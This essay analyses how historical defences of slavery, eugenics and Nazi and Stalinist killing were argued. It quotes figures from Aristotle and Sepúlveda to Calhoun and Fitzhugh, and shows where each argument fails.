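# Intellectual justifications for slavery, eugenics and totalitarian violence, and why their refutations were slow to prevail

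## What counts as a sophisticated justification, and where the examples come from

Between about 1830 and 1953, professors, judges, ministers, physicians and philosophers published defences of slavery in the United States, the forced sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit, the Nazi killing of disabled people and Jews, and Stalin's executions and deportations. Many of these defences appeared as books, court opinions and scholarly articles. The writers stated premises, cited evidence and answered objections, and educated readers accepted their arguments. Other writers showed what was wrong with the arguments, often while the practices were still under way, but the practices mostly continued.

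A justification is sophisticated if its author gives reasons that a reader could check, and a reader who checks them only briefly finds nothing wrong.

### Moral sophistry

A moral argument is sophistry when it persuades because its fault is hard to see. The fault may lie in a premise, a definition or the logic. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024) begins from the narrower everyday sense, in which sophistry is persuasive but logically invalid reasoning. Its example is an argument for the death penalty. If milder punishments deter crime, the state should not execute people; milder punishments do not deter crime; so the state should execute people. Someone already inclined to agree will notice nothing wrong. But the first premise covers only the case where milder punishments work, so nothing follows from it about the case where they fail.

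People miss faults of this kind surprisingly often. Clark and Bringsjord report a study in which participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant drink wine, and that some of the wine drinkers there are gourmets. Seventy-eight per cent concluded that some of the Frenchmen are gourmets, which doesn't follow, because the gourmets could all be Italian.

Many of the historical defences fail because their premises are false, not because their logic is bad. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and a defence of slavery can easily be valid. Suppose that people who cannot manage their own lives are better off under a master, and that the members of some group cannot manage their own lives. It follows that the members of that group are better off under a master. A reader who checks only the logic will accept this argument, and one who has heard the claim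 about the group since childhood will accept the premises too. The narrow definition would not cover this argument. Clark and Bringsjord later widen their account to include false premises as well as bad inferences, and one kind of argument they list is a valid one built on false premises that the audience already believes. This kind fits much of the historical material better than their opening definition does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, Aristotle already counted deductions as fallacious if their premises only appear to be acceptable to most people or to the wise.

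A false premise can be a false belief about what is possible, as well as a false statement of fact about people. Buchanan (2021), in *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving it Is Not Enough*, argues that excessive pessimism about how much progress toward justice is possible helps injustice persist, even among people who have the right principles and the power to act on them. An American who thought slavery regrettable but was sure that ending it would bring social collapse was in roughly this position.

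In a shifted definition, which logicians call equivocation, a word changes its meaning between premises. An invented example is the argument that "it is permissible to destroy parasites; people who live off the work of others are parasites; so it is permissible to destroy people who live off the work of others." The argument seems to work only if the reader misses that "parasite" means an organism such as a tapeworm in the first premise and is an insult in the second. If the word keeps its biological meaning throughout, the second premise is false, and if it keeps the insulting meaning, the first premise is the claim in dispute.

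Clark and Bringsjord also require that the sophist knows the argument is faulty, or at least could suspect it. This condition is worth dropping for historical purposes, because the private beliefs of a Virginia professor in 1832 are hard to establish, and many of these authors were probably sincere. So "moral sophistry" is better treated as a description of an argument than as an accusation against its author.

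### Propaganda, honest error and rationalisation

Propaganda is material that someone spreads to produce a belief or an action, by whatever means work. It can be a poster, a rumour or the suppression of a newspaper, and it needs no argument. Many sophisticated arguments served as propaganda, but showing that a text served a campaign does not show where its reasoning fails.

Honest error is a separate case. Most past scientific theories have turned out to be false, as Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* points out, but the scientists who held them may still have been justified on the evidence they had. The same may be true of some people who accepted false claims about heredity. How far this excuses them depends on how they formed and maintained the belief. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Only Goes So Far*, imagines Anne, who puts rat poison in Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar. Her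 belief excuses her if she had no reason to suspect anything, but not if her roommate warned her the day before and she tuned out. In 1835 northern abolitionists tried to flood the South with literature arguing that slavery was immoral. Southern ministers led the denunciation of this literature, so they could not plead that nobody had warned them.

Rationalisation is finding arguments to defend a conclusion one already holds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a woman, Dana, whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in her change. She notices and immediately thinks of reasons to keep it: he should be more careful, last week's papers were wet, everybody does it. She would have thought it plainly wrong for anyone else to keep the money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis define rationalisation more narrowly than this,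 because they think it is often fine to look for reasons after forming a view. They call it rationalisation when something irrelevant to the truth, such as self-interest, both produced the preference and biased the search for reasons. They also exclude deliberate lies, so Dana has to believe her excuses, at least a little and for a while. The broader habit of weighing evidence and arguments so as to reach the conclusion one wants is called motivated reasoning.

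Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two questions for diagnosing rationalisation. Would the person have been about as confident without these particular reasons? And would the person have found the reasons good enough without already favouring the conclusion? Yes to the first and no to the second points to rationalisation, though they say that neither answer proves it. With dead authors, one can only guess at the answers from letters, incomes and changes of position.

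Two cautions come from the same paper. A person who is rationalising can still arrive at a good argument, so the motive does not tell us whether the reasoning is sound. Deciding that opponents are rationalising is also a convenient way to dismiss them. It is safer to ask what is wrong with an argument before asking why someone wanted to believe it.

### Refutation and uptake

A refutation is a published argument or finding that shows a premise is false or a step is invalid. Aristotle defined it more strictly, as a proof of the opposite conclusion. In the weaker sense, refuting an argument for slavery removes one support for slavery but does not prove slavery wrong.

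Uptake is the acceptance of a refutation by people in a position to act on it, such as legislators, judges, hospital directors or enough voters. A correct refutation can fail to gain uptake even in a laboratory. In an experiment that Clark and Bringsjord describe, participants saw two competing arguments about the same reasoning problem. On half of the problems, one argument was valid and written by hand, and the other was invalid and generated by a computer program that exploits common errors of reasoning. Participants tended to prefer the program's argument and were confident in their choice. These were short puzzles, whereas in a debate over slavery many of the readers also had money and standing to lose.

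### Four settings

Hindsight influenced the choice of cases, since the defenders eventually lost in all of them. The figures that follow measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the cases.

**American slavery.** The 1860 federal census counted about 3.95 million enslaved people in a population of 31.4 million, roughly one person in eight. Enslaved people were the majority in South Carolina and Mississippi. In *Southerners and Proslavery Arguments*, Loveland and Crowther (2023) write that southern writers stopped apologising for slavery and began to praise it in the early 1830s. Historians call this writing, which continued until the Civil War, the proslavery argument. Loveland and Crowther think its tone was newer than its content. Its writers included Thomas Dew, a professor of political economy in Virginia; Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister; and Josiah Nott, an Alabama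 physician who held that Africans came from a separate creation.

**Eugenic sterilisation.** Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and some thirty other American states followed. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, a few of them as late as the 1970s. Germany passed its own law in 1933 and sterilised around 400,000. Biologists and psychiatrists wrote most of the arguments for sterilisation, and judges and clergymen endorsed it.

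In 1920 the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a short book arguing that doctors should be allowed to kill patients whose lives they considered worthless. German doctors began to kill disabled patients in 1939. They had gassed about 70,000 by August 1941, when Hitler halted the central programme, but hospitals went on killing by starvation and drugs. Historians' estimates of the total range from 200,000 to 300,000. By 1945 the Nazi state had also murdered about six million Jews. Jurists and physicians supplied much of the reasoning for these killings, often in the language of public health or self-defence.

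**Stalinist terror.** The terror lasted from 1929, when the forced collectivisation of farms began, to Stalin's death in 1953. The famine that followed collectivisation killed at least five million people. The secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, and some 18 million people passed through the labour camps and colonies. Party theorists wrote the official defence. Andrei Vyshinsky, who prosecuted the Moscow show trials, was a law professor. In France, the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the trials a qualified defence in *Humanism and Terror* (1947).

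### Three tests

Since the logic is often valid, a reader needs other ways to find the fault. Three simple methods reveal many of these faults.

One test is to swap the parties and see whether the author would still accept the argument. A landlord might say, "I may read my tenant's letters because I own the letter box," but would he agree if he were the tenant? Dana's excuses fail this test because she would not have accepted them from anyone else. A defender can always reply that the parties differ in a relevant way. That reply is useful because he then has to name the difference, which gives other people a premise they can check.

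Another test is to ask what else the argument proves. If the town may take Mary's shop because the town would earn more from it than she does, the same reason would let the town take the mayor's house. An argument proves too much when its premises also justify something its author rejects, and the author must then give up at least one premise. The test does not identify which one. It also fails against an author who accepts the extra conclusion, as George Fitzhugh did when he suggested that the northern states would need some form of slavery for their own immigrant workers.

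It also helps to ask who was left out of the evidence. Suppose a report says that the boarders like the food, and its evidence is that the cook asked all the kitchen staff and nobody complained. All of that may be true, but the evidence leaves out the boarders. Of the three tests, this one needs the most outside knowledge, because a reader has to know whom the author could have asked but didn't.

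### On what ground the verdict rests

All this assumes that the conclusions were monstrous. Most people now agree, but most people once agreed that slavery was normal, so agreement alone is weak support. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with the historian Christopher Brown, enslaved people periodically attacked slavery in earlier civilisations, but there was no lasting campaign against it before the British movement of the 1700s. He takes this as a sign that abolition was not inevitable. Without it, most people today might find slavery unremarkable, which makes present agreement even weaker support.

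In the nineteenth century, nearly the whole world came to agree that people have a right not to be enslaved. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how anyone could know that this was learning, and not merely change, without assuming the answer. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging the process that produced the new belief. If people changed their minds because they had corrected a bias, or had tried another way of living and seen how it went, there is reason to think that the new view is better. Emancipation is an example of both. Anderson (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after slavery, and how the freed people fought over its terms. Their participation partly corrected racist beliefs about them, and it produced more freedom than the abstract moral arguments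 of many white abolitionists would have.

The changes of opinion differ by this standard. Opinion turned against slavery while more of the people affected were gaining a voice, whereas support for the Nazi and Stalinist killings grew while governments were closing newspapers and imprisoning or shooting critics.

A defender of slavery could object that this still begs the question, because it assumes that the experience of the enslaved counts as evidence. He would have trouble rejecting that assumption, though, because proslavery writers made claims about that experience themselves. John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina senator, called slavery a great blessing to both races, and a claim that slavery is good for the enslaved makes their testimony relevant.

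The Nazi case needs another ground, because nobody claimed that the killing was good for Jews. That ground is mainly the principles that defenders of the killing already held. They generally accepted that it is wrong to kill harmless and innocent people, which is why they went to such trouble to argue that the victims were dangerous, guilty or barely alive. The same holds for Stalin's prosecutors, who fabricated conspiracies. Once the false claims about the victims are removed, the killing is wrong by the defenders' own principle. This argument doesn't work against someone who sees nothing wrong in killing the harmless, but such a person doesn't need a sophisticated justification. The people who wrote these justifications evidently thought their readers needed one.

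## The argument that some people are slaves by nature

The best-known philosophical defence of slavery takes up a few pages in the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*, which he wrote around 350 BC. Aristotle held that some people are by nature fit for others to own and direct. This is natural slavery, and he argued for it roughly as follows:

1. In everything made of parts, one part rules and another obeys, and this is good for both.
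2. Some people lack the power to deliberate. They can follow another person's reasoning, but they cannot work out for themselves what to do.
3. Such people are better off under a master, as tame animals are better off under human care.
4. So slavery is both useful and right for them.

Aristotle thought that reason and ordinary observation both confirmed that some people are slaves by nature. He was arguing against people, whom he does not name, who held that a master's rule is contrary to nature, that only law makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is therefore unjust.

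### Where the argument fails

Most readers will grant that some people have to direct others. Aristotle's examples of rule are the soul over the body, the intellect over the appetites, humans over tame animals, and men over women, which he thought as obvious as the others. He says himself that these are not all the same kind of rule. The soul rules the body like a despot, whereas the intellect rules the appetites more as a statesman rules citizens. A ship's captain directs the sailors without owning them. The need for rulers therefore supports ownership only if some people really do stand to others as a body stands to a soul.

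Aristotle's evidence that some people are slaves by nature is thin. He writes that the slave has "no deliberative faculty at all," but he also mentions a man in Syracuse who earned money by teaching slaves their duties, and says that rich masters leave their households to stewards and spend their own time on philosophy or politics. In Greece these stewards were often slaves, and running an estate requires deliberation about what to buy, whom to send where and what to do when the harvest fails. A defender could say that Aristotle means deliberation about how to live, not about managing a household. That reading is more plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to check. A slave has almost no chance to decide how to live, so his master never sees him do it and can easily conclude that he can't.

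Aristotle also could not say who the natural slaves were. He writes that nature intends to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that the opposite often happens, and that nobody can see a soul. He also admits that a war may be unjust and that men of the highest rank may be captured and sold. On his own theory, then, some of the people the Greeks enslaved were not natural slaves, and their masters held them only by force. He doesn't suggest how to identify these people or free them.

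The claim that slaves benefit from slavery is also weak. Aristotle says that a natural master and a natural slave share an interest and can even be friends. But in Book III he adds that the master rules mainly for his own sake, and looks after the slave because he would have nobody to rule if the slave died. A farmer shares an interest with his ox in the same way. Even a real benefit would not give the master a right to own the slave, just as doctors do not own the patients they help.

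### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

In 1550 the emperor Charles V ordered a halt to further conquest in the Americas until a panel of jurists and theologians had considered whether it was just. The panel met in Valladolid, Spain, in August and September that year, and again in April and May 1551. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, the emperor's chaplain and chronicler, who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, defended the conquests. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and bishop who had first gone to the West Indies in 1502, opposed them. According to Derek Hughes, the two men never faced each other. Sepúlveda spoke, Las Casas then read out a very long treatise, a theologian on the panel summarised it, and the rest of the quarrel was mostly on paper. Las Casas published his side of that exchange in 1552, and Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) translate it in *Contained Herein Is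 a Debate or Disputation*.

Sepúlveda gave four grounds for war against the Indians: they were natural slaves, they committed crimes against nature, war would save people they would otherwise sacrifice, and conquest would open the way for missionaries.

Sepúlveda followed Aristotle closely on natural slavery. In *De la justa causa de la guerra contra los indios*, he writes that the Indians are barbarous by nature and refuse the rule of more prudent people, though that rule would bring them great benefits. He admits that the Mexicans were an awkward case, because they had cities, trade and elected kings. In the excerpts from the same dialogue in Columbia College's *The New World*, he replies that this proves only that they are not bears or monkeys. He takes their institutions as a sign that they were born to slavery, since they obeyed their kings willingly and had no land of their own to leave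 to their heirs. It is hard to see what evidence could have counted in their favour. He treated their obedience to a government as servility, though Spaniards also obeyed their king, and he would have treated the lack of a government as savagery.

Las Casas's *In Defense of the Indians* distinguishes between two kinds of barbarians in Aristotle. Those in Book I are too dull-witted to govern themselves, while those in Book III are foreigners with lawful kings of their own. Las Casas argued that the Indians belonged to the second kind because they had kingdoms, judges, laws and commerce. He also noted that a Roman historian had called the Spaniards barbaric and wild, and asked whether the Romans would have been entitled to divide up Sepúlveda's ancestors and send them to dig for gold. He objected, too, that Sepúlveda had relied on the chronicler Oviedo, a royal official who inspected gold in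 the colonies, and had not asked the missionaries who had lived among the Indians for years.

This did not refute Aristotle's theory. Las Casas agreed that some barbarians are unfit to govern themselves and denied only that the Indians were among them, so a later writer could accept everything he said about Mexico and still claim that another people were unfit. (Las Casas had once suggested bringing in African slaves to spare the Indians, which he came to regret.) But he also argued that even if the Indians had no keenness of mind, a wise man may not force an ignorant one to submit to him. He reasoned that people have many duties that nobody may force them to perform, and that nobody punishes a bad man unless he rebels or harms others.

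Las Casas answered the charge that the Indians had committed crimes against nature, such as idolatry and cannibalism, by arguing that punishment requires jurisdiction. The church could judge its own members, but the Indians had never joined it, and St Paul had asked what business he had judging outsiders.

The appeal to human sacrifice was Sepúlveda's strongest argument, and it still carries weight because most people think it can be right to use force to stop a massacre. He claimed that the Mexicans had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, so thirty years of Spanish rule had saved 600,000. Las Casas said the true figure was not even fifty a year, or the country could not have been so populous. He put the number who had died under the Spaniards at twenty million. Neither man had a count, and historians now attribute most of the deaths to epidemics, which weakens Las Casas's comparison.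 He was on firmer ground in arguing that anyone who justifies a war by the lives it will save must also count the lives it will take. He also argued, more awkwardly for his own side, that the Indians sacrificed people out of an honest error about what God wanted, and that this error was hard to disprove by reason alone.

Sepúlveda argued that resentment was no objection to using force in support of preaching, because a delirious patient also hates his physician and a naughty boy his teacher. He took the comparison from St Augustine. Las Casas replied, in the translation by Glanville and colleagues, that Augustine was writing about heretics, whom the church could compel because they had already been baptised. He pointed out that Sepúlveda had added the word "infidels" to a sentence of Augustine's, which made it seem to cover the Indians. He also argued that soldiers who rob and kill make people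 hate the religion the soldiers profess.

The panel never gave a collective ruling, and both men claimed to have won. Each got part of what he wanted. The Crown refused to license Sepúlveda's book, and he had to publish a shorter defence in Rome. The encyclopedia article *Sepúlveda, Juan Ginés De* reports that the Spanish government rejected his central argument, while the municipal council of Mexico City sent him its thanks. The Crown had already forbidden the enslavement of Indians before the debate, in the New Laws of 1542, and African slavery was not on the panel's agenda. Commanders such as Pedro de Valdivia in Chile ignored the halt to conquest, and in 1556 the Crown allowed expansion again.

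### Aristotle in the American South

In the nineteenth century, Southern defenders of slavery used Aristotle's theory to argue that Black Americans, a group Las Casas had not defended, were natural slaves. According to *Aristotle and the Proslavery Writings of the Antebellum South* (Farris, 2025), George Frederick Holmes, Thomas Dew, Albert Taylor Bledsoe and George Fitzhugh all made this argument. They combined it with appeals to the Bible, claims about racial inferiority and the doctrine, which Calhoun made famous, that slavery was a positive good.

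It helped proslavery writers that their readers admired the ancients. Jodoin (2019), in *Pro-slavery and the Classics in Antebellum America, 1840–1860*, tells of a Kentucky politician, John Rowan, who killed a man in a duel in 1801. Most historians accept that the quarrel began when the man questioned Rowan's Greek and Latin, though in another version it began over a card game. Jodoin thinks that proslavery literature would have collapsed, or looked fundamentally different, without its classical sources. The claim that it would have collapsed seems too strong, given how much of the literature rested on Scripture and race. But Aristotle did let a planter think of himself as continuing the tradition of Athens rather than defending his income from cotton.

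Aristotle could not say how to recognise a natural slave. Race also seemed to solve this problem, because a Southern writer could point to skin colour. But colour helps only if it goes with an inability to deliberate, and that is a factual claim, which race scientists later tried to support with measurements. The laws of the slave states suggest that legislators did not quite believe it. Janney, a Virginia Quaker, lists some of these laws in *Samuel M. Janney essays*, which he wrote against a proslavery minister. They prohibited education for slaves and put them on trial for crimes. The ban on education would have been unnecessary if slaves could not learn, and the trials would have made little sense if they could not deliberate.

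American slavery was also hereditary, and Aristotle gives little support for that. He mentions the belief that good men have good children, and says that nature intends this but often fails to achieve it. If so, the child of a natural slave may be naturally free, and a law that enslaves every child of an enslaved mother will wrongly enslave some people even by Aristotle's standard.

### Lincoln's note and Clay's letter

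Abraham Lincoln attacked these arguments in a private note, *Notes Regarding Slavery*, which his editors tentatively date to July 1854. He asks why, if A can prove that he may enslave B, B may not use the same argument to prove that he may enslave A. He then considers three reasons A might give for treating the two cases differently.

If A may enslave B because A's skin is lighter, then A must be a slave to the first man he meets whose skin is lighter than his own. If the reason is intellect, A must be a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer than he is. If the reason is self-interest, then B may enslave A as soon as it is in B's interest.

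The replies about colour and intellect both show that the argument would let someone else enslave its defender, unless he has more of the quality in question than anyone else alive. Appealing to interest is worse for him, because two people can each profit from enslaving the other, and each would then have a right to do it.

Henry Clay, the Kentucky politician, had already published the argument about intellect in a public letter of February 1849, which favoured gradual emancipation as Kentucky prepared to revise its constitution. Janney quotes the passage at length. Clay says that the argument from intellectual inferiority "would prove entirely too much." It would allow a more advanced white nation to enslave a less advanced one and, if applied to individuals as well, would allow the wisest man in the world to enslave everyone else. Clay does not examine whether Black people are in fact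 inferior, and his objection does not depend on the answer. He adds that if white people do have greater gifts, they have a duty to instruct others.

Clay's own conduct fell well short of this. The Frederick Douglass Papers Project reports that he held about fifty slaves at a time and estimated that he had freed eight or ten in his whole life. The Liberator Files' *March 16, 1849* summarises his plan as freeing people slowly, removing them from the state to a colony and paying for the journey out of their own labour. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison signed his reply "Yours, for immediate emancipation without expatriation." Clay's failings do not weaken his argument about the wisest man.

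### Whether a difference of kind rescues the defender

Lincoln and Clay's argument defeats any defence of slavery that depends on the enslaver having more of some quality, such as intelligence, civilisation, strength or lightness of skin. Defenders can respond in several ways, some better than others.

One way to defend the argument is to accept that it applies to white people too, as W. A. Smith, the minister whom Janney was answering, did. He admitted that slavery would be equally proper for white people in the same intellectual and moral condition. His position was consistent, but it was easy for him to take because nobody was proposing to look for such people in his congregation and enslave them.

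Another response is to accept the principle but limit it by prudence. Sepúlveda had done this three centuries earlier. In his dialogue, a doubter named Leopold asks whether a wise younger brother should take the throne from a foolish elder one. Sepúlveda's spokesman grants that the wisest should always rule, but says that good doctors do not attempt a cure that may kill the patient. This limit would keep the wisest man from enslaving everyone else, at least where people would resist. But it also counts against the war of conquest that Sepúlveda recommended, which is far more dangerous than a change of king.

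A stronger reply is that the relevant difference is one of kind, not degree. Adults may decide things for small children, but it does not follow that a clever adult may decide things for a slightly less clever one, because small children cannot yet run their own lives and two ordinary adults can. Aristotle himself insists that ruler and subject differ in kind, and that a difference of degree is never a difference of kind. Lincoln's argument about intellect therefore does not refute Aristotle's theory.

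But a proslavery writer in the 1850s needed more than a difference of kind between some people and others. He needed the line to fall between the races, with every white person above it and every Black person below. The ability to run one's own life did not divide people this way. Free Black Americans were running farms, churches and newspapers, and some white people could not look after themselves, yet no one proposed to sell them. If the writer drew the line at race itself, whatever a person's abilities, he no longer had a reason why race should matter. He then could not answer the question at the start of Lincoln's note, why B could not say that his kind may enslave A's.

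A defender of natural slavery may argue from group averages, saying that the law cannot test everyone and so must classify people by group. He would not accept this argument if his own group had the lower average. Group membership was not clear-cut. Sally Hemings was enslaved at Thomas Jefferson's plantation in Virginia. Seven of her children's eight great-grandparents were European, but the children were born slaves because their mother was one.

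Some people in every society cannot run their own lives, but the usual response is to appoint a guardian, who must act for their benefit. A guardian may not sell his ward to pay his own debts. In the slave states, as Janney notes, a creditor could take a slave and sell him to pay the owner's debts.

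## Proslavery arguments from Scripture, wage labour and the definition of slavery

Few American voters had read Aristotle, so proslavery writers started from beliefs that most critics of slavery shared: that the Bible is the word of God, that many factory workers lived badly, and that people need a government. They argued that no one who held these beliefs could consistently call slavery a sin.

### Scripture

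Religious works outsold all other proslavery writing, according to John Patrick Daly's *Proslavery Writing*. The most popular was Stringfellow's *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841). Stringfellow and the ministers who followed him reasoned that slaveholding could not be a sin, because God does not approve of sin and plainly approved of slaveholders. They argued that God blessed Abraham while Abraham held slaves, that the Ten Commandments mention servants twice without forbidding anyone to own them, and that Leviticus 25 lets the Israelites keep foreigners as slaves for life. They added that Jesus never condemned slavery, though it was everywhere in the Roman empire, and that Paul told slaves to obey their masters and sent the runaway Onesimus back to his master.

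Readers could find these passages in the Bible, but not the popular claim that Noah had condemned Africans to slavery. In Genesis 9 Noah curses his grandson Canaan, and Janney, the Quaker who answered W. A. Smith, pointed out that Africans in America did not descend from Canaan. Janney thought Smith had been prudent to leave the curse out of his speech.

Charles Hodge, a theologian at Princeton, New Jersey, gave the argument a more careful form in 1836. He distinguished slaveholding from the laws that governed slaves in a particular place. He thought laws keeping slaves from marriage or religious instruction were wrong, but he regarded them as abuses, just as cruelty is an abuse of a father's authority. He argued that the apostles had denounced idolatry everywhere, though it was as deeply rooted as slavery, so fear of giving offence could not explain why they did not denounce slaveholders.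 Elliott reprinted Hodge in 1860 in *Cotton Is King, and Pro-Slavery Arguments*, alongside Stringfellow and other Southerners.

The best-known debate on the subject was an exchange of public letters in 1845, the year the Baptists split into northern and southern churches over slaveholding. Both writers were Baptist ministers. Richard Fuller lived in South Carolina, and Francis Wayland was president of Brown University in Rhode Island and had written a widely used textbook of moral philosophy. Bledsoe's *An Essay on Liberty and Slavery* (1856) quotes each man's statement of the question. Fuller asked whether it was "necessarily, and amid all circumstances, a crime" to hold people who labour for another without their consent. Wayland said that it was wrong always and everywhere.

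This made Fuller's task much easier, because he needed only one innocent slaveholder, such as Abraham. But it also let him win the debate without defending slavery as it was practised in South Carolina.

Wayland answered that God may permit something without approving of it. The Old Testament also permits a man to have several wives and to divorce them easily, and Jesus said that Moses had allowed divorce only because the people's hearts were hard. The argument from Abraham would therefore also justify polygamy, which Fuller did not want his congregation to practise. Janney made the same point four years later by asking whether Abraham's conduct with Hagar, the servant he took as a concubine, was meant as an example to modern slaveholders.

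Wayland argued that the apostles in the New Testament taught principles from which people could work out for themselves that slavery was wrong, chiefly the command to love one's neighbour as oneself. He compared the apostles' instruction that slaves obey to the command that Christians turn the other cheek, which gives nobody the right to hit them. He thought that if the apostles had openly banned slavery, slaves and masters would have gone to war throughout the Roman Empire.

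That last claim was the weakest part of his case. Hodge's remark about idolatry counts against it, and Fuller could add that the apostles had admitted slaveholders to their churches, though they would hardly have admitted unrepentant thieves. Many readers believed that the apostles would have named any grave sin openly, and they had some reason to side with Fuller.

Even so, Fuller's conclusion would not have helped a South Carolina planter much. If the law of Moses permits slavery, it also limits it. Exodus 21 frees a slave whose master knocks out one of his teeth. Deuteronomy 23, which Janney quoted, forbids returning a runaway to his master, whereas Congress in 1850 made it a crime to hide one. Anyone who took the apostles' silence as approval would also have to approve of enslaving Europeans, since Roman slaves came from many peoples, and of Roman treatment of slaves, which Janney called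 a system of "the most unrelenting barbarity."

Janney weakened his case when he argued that Abraham's 318 servants were probably volunteers and that Hebrew servitude was always temporary. Leviticus 25 allows the Israelites to keep foreign slaves for ever and leave them to their children. A Southern minister could easily rebut Janney by citing this passage, and his congregation might then ignore Janney's better arguments.

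Critics also appealed to the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Janney reports that defenders of slavery usually answered that a master has to treat his slave only as he would want to be treated if he were a slave. The rule does need some limit, since a judge may jail a burglar even though he would not want to go to prison himself. But the judge can accept that another judge should jail him if he commits a burglary. A master could make a similar argument only if he accepted that other people might enslave him and his children when the family had done nothing wrong.

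In *Fragment of Notes on Pro-slavery Theology*, which his editors date between May 1857 and October 1858, Lincoln asks who is to decide what God wants in a particular case. Frederick Ross, a minister, had recently published *Slavery Ordained of God*, though modern scholars doubt that Lincoln read it. Lincoln imagines that Ross owns a slave and has to decide whether God wills the man to be free. God gives no audible answer, the Bible gives at most an answer whose meaning people can dispute, and nobody thinks of asking the slave. The decision is left to Ross, who sits in the shade with gloves on, eating bread that the slave is earning in the sun. If he decides that the man should be free, he will have to earn his own bread.

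Ross might still have read the Bible correctly, and an abolitionist in Boston who owned no slaves lost nothing by his own reading. But where the text was unclear, Ross's comfort was a good reason not to take his word. The same was true of many other ministers. Daly writes that a higher proportion of ministers owned slaves than of any other profession in the South.

### Wage labour

John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good" in a Senate speech of 6 February 1837 against receiving antislavery petitions. Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good* reprints much of the speech. Calhoun argues that in every wealthy and civilised society one part of the community has lived on the labour of the other, and that only the method varies. He says that ancient rulers used brute force and superstition, and that modern ones use what he calls subtle and artful fiscal contrivances. He describes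 the Southern method as direct and patriarchal, and claims that few countries leave so much to the labourer. He invites his listeners to compare an old slave, among his family and under the care of a kind master, with a pauper in a European poorhouse. He also claims that slavery spares the South the conflict between labour and capital.

Many socialists would have accepted Calhoun's claim that in every wealthy society one part has lived "on the labor of the other." But a practice can be universal and still be wrong. If the rich have always lived off the poor, that may be a reason to reduce the exploitation, and it is no reason to choose the form in which the poor cannot leave. Calhoun's phrase is also broad enough to cover both a landlord who collects rent and a master who has people whipped for working slowly.

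Calhoun compares a fortunate slave with an unfortunate worker. The comparison would have favoured slavery less if he had chosen a slave whose master had died in debt, since the heirs might sell the family and friends who were supposed to comfort him. Calhoun says that he appeals to facts, but he gives no figures and cites no slave. The claim about social peace is also weak. Slaves rarely went on strike because their masters could flog them for it. Smith boasts in *Lectures on the Philosophy and Practice of Slavery* (1856) that no communities on earth are so free from insurrection as the Southern states, but he admits in the same passage that many Southerners live in "a constant state of feverish excitement" about slave revolts.

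James Henry Hammond, a South Carolina planter, took up the comparison in the Senate in March 1858. He said that every society needs a class to do its menial work, and that this class supports the rest as a mudsill, the lowest timber in the frame, supports a house. He claimed that the South had found a race suited to the purpose while the North used its own people, and he told Northern senators that their manual workers were essentially slaves too. The difference, he said, was that Southern slaves were "hired for life and well compensated," while Northern workers were hired by the day and nobody looked after them.

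Somebody has to dig ditches and wash floors, but that does not mean the same people must do it all their lives, or that their children must do it after them. The word "hired" also does not fit, because a hired man has agreed to the work and can give notice.

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, made the most thorough comparison of slavery with wage labour in *Cannibals All! or, Slaves Without Masters* (1857). He starts from the claim that labour creates all value and that people with skill or capital take part of it as profit. Northerners liked to say that free labour was more profitable than slave labour. Fitzhugh replies that they were therefore boasting of taking more from their workers than a master takes from his slaves. He claims that the slave has no cares once the day's work is over, whereas the free worker must keep a family on what his employer has left him. He concludes that employers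 have all the advantages of masters and none of the obligations.

The argument about profit confuses the size of the profit with the share that the worker keeps. Suppose that a free worker makes $10 worth of cloth in a week and gets $6, while a slave makes $6 worth and gets food and clothing worth $3. The employer makes a profit of $4 and the master only $3. Yet the free worker has twice as much to live on, and he keeps 60 per cent of what he makes, compared with 50 per cent for the slave. These invented figures show that higher profits do not imply harsher treatment, because the profit may be higher when the worker produces more.

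Much of what Fitzhugh and Hammond said about industrial workers was true. In 1842 a British commission reported that mine owners were sending children as young as six underground to sit in the dark and open ventilation doors. Workers who fell ill or grew old often had only charity or the poorhouse. Many Northerners who hated slavery said little about this, which made them easy to accuse of hypocrisy.

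The misery of wage workers is a reason to improve their condition, but it is a reason to own them only if ownership is at least part of the remedy. A government can impose obligations on employers without letting them own their workers, as Parliament did when it responded to the report on the mines by banning women, girls and boys under ten from working underground. The slave also lacked the security that Fitzhugh claimed for him. Fitzhugh writes that the English poor labour under all the disadvantages of slavery and have "none of the rights of slaves." But a Southern slave could not bring a civil suit or testify against a white man, as Janney had noted, so a slave whose master failed to feed him had little means of enforcing his rights.

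Fitzhugh himself concedes much of this. He says that Northern workers who could not bear their employers went west and became landowners, a way out that no slave had. He also treats the North's failure to answer his earlier book as an admission that free society had failed, but people ignore books for many reasons. Leading abolitionists had also answered him in person when he travelled north. They told him that their system was bad but the South's was worse, and he reports only the first half as a concession.

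He also describes how he found his best authority, Aristotle. After his trip he bought a copy of the *Politics* in New York and was surprised that its theory of society was the same as his own. He adds that the world found the doctrine merely repulsive when it came from him, whereas Aristotle's name gave it two thousand years of approval. By then he had been defending slavery in print for several years, so his appeal to Aristotle fits the definition of rationalisation, though the story could also be an honest account of finding a thinker who agreed with him.

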